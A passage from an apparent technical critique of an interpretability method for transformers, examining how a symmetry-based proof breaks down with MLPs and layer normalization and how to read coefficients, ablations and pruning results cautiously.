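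Without the repair, the remainder contains a faint uniform background. This background would be about 6% of the squared norm for a head that matches partners among 16 tokens, and negligible with thousands of tokens. The uniform direction matters more if the rare embeddings have a mean of zero, because J then distinguishes common tokens from rare ones. The uniform direction then needs its own coefficient, which raises the number of directions in the two-layer network from 28 to 37.

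### Feed-forward layers and layer normalization

The extension to feed-forward layers (MLPs) depends on a doubtful step, in which Musat and colleagues swap the order of a rotation and the non-linear function f. A half-turn changes x to −x, so the swap requires f(−x) = −f(x). For ReLU at x = 2, the left side is 0 and the right side is −2. For GELU, the paper's own example, the two sides are about −0.05 and −1.95.

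The proof uses the half-turn symmetry to show that a key–query matrix can't mix tokens with positions. If an MLP breaks this symmetry, attention layers can learn to compare tokens with positions. The basis has no direction for such a comparison, so it would appear in the remainder as a non-zero block between token and position vectors.

The token half of the argument also has a practical difficulty. Renaming tokens can permute the neurons only if each token has at least one neuron of its own, but each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons and the vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens.

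The position problem would be solved if the MLP's non-linear function multiplied each clock hand by a number that depends only on the hand's length, because rotating the hand before or after this step would give the same result. Giving each position on a ring its own coordinate would also work, since a shift would then only permute the coordinates, and ReLU gives the same result before or after a permutation. Standard language models do neither, so the extension remains unproven for them.

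Evidence from trained networks is limited. In Xu's networks, MLPs removed the low-dimensional pattern and also worsened generalization after a comparable amount of training. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't test the extension because the task and coordinates were different.

Layer normalization is less of a problem in its simplest form, because dividing a vector by its length commutes with any rotation. Ordinary networks also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which generally doesn't commute with rotations. Musat and colleagues allow gains that result from applying the token and position matrices to the vector of all ones. But they also assume that this vector is orthogonal to every token and position vector, so those matrices map it to zero and the condition, as stated, allows no gain at all. Equal gains in every coordinate would be safe. In a trained network,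 multiplying the gains into the next weight matrices before projecting helps describe the network but doesn't repair the proof.

MLPs also limit what can be inferred from attention coefficients, even when the coefficients are correct. Two networks with the same coefficients could still compute different functions, much as the clock and pizza algorithms are different but can use the same frequencies.

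### Misreading a coefficient

Coefficients for tokens and positions are on different scales. A position vector with four frequencies has a squared length of 4, while a token vector typically has a squared length of about 1. In network A, the coefficient of 2.35 for "one position back" in layer 1 therefore produces a score of 9.4, while the larger coefficient of 5.79 for matching tokens in layer 3 typically produces a score of at most about 5.8. Multiplying each coefficient by the squared length of the vectors it applies to makes the coefficients easier to compare.

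A large coefficient may still have little effect on the output, so ablation is needed even when the label is clear. The two-layer network had learned the permanent pairs, but the induction head usually overrode them. Xu found something similar with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features. Three to five of its several hundred features correlated strongly with the number of marked tokens or their positions. Setting these features to zero lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, and the largest drop came early in training, when accuracy was still low.

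The effect of an ablation can also change during training. In Chaudhari's network, removing the character-counting subspace had no effect at first. As the network learned to count, the same ablation raised the loss more and more and suppressed line-break predictions. Ablations should therefore be repeated at several checkpoints before a direction is called unimportant.

Many small coefficients can have a large combined effect. Suppose that 50 directions each add 0.1 to the score of the correct position. Removing one lowers that position's weight in the softmax by about 10%, which may not change any answer, but removing all 50 divides the weight by about 148. A list of the largest coefficients would leave out the whole group. The pruning algorithm would probably detect the combined effect, because it measures the loss again after every deletion. Deleting directions in groups as well as one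 at a time would also reveal such effects.

Pruning keeps only the directions that help on the test data, so the choice of data affects the result. The two-hop networks received only rare tokens, so their test sequences could not show whether a direction is useful for common ones. Small batches add uncertainty. With 64 sequences, an accuracy of 0.922 has a standard error of about 0.03, or two sequences.

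The algorithm also uses the same batch and random embeddings in every comparison. This makes the comparisons consistent, but with 1,428 directions, it may keep some only because of chance similarities between the embeddings in that batch. Testing the finished circuit on new sequences with new embeddings would show whether it generalizes.

The loss limit τ needs similar checks. One could repeat the pruning with several limits, batches and random orders, and report how often each direction survives. A direction that survives in nearly every run is much safer to include in the description than one that survives in only one.
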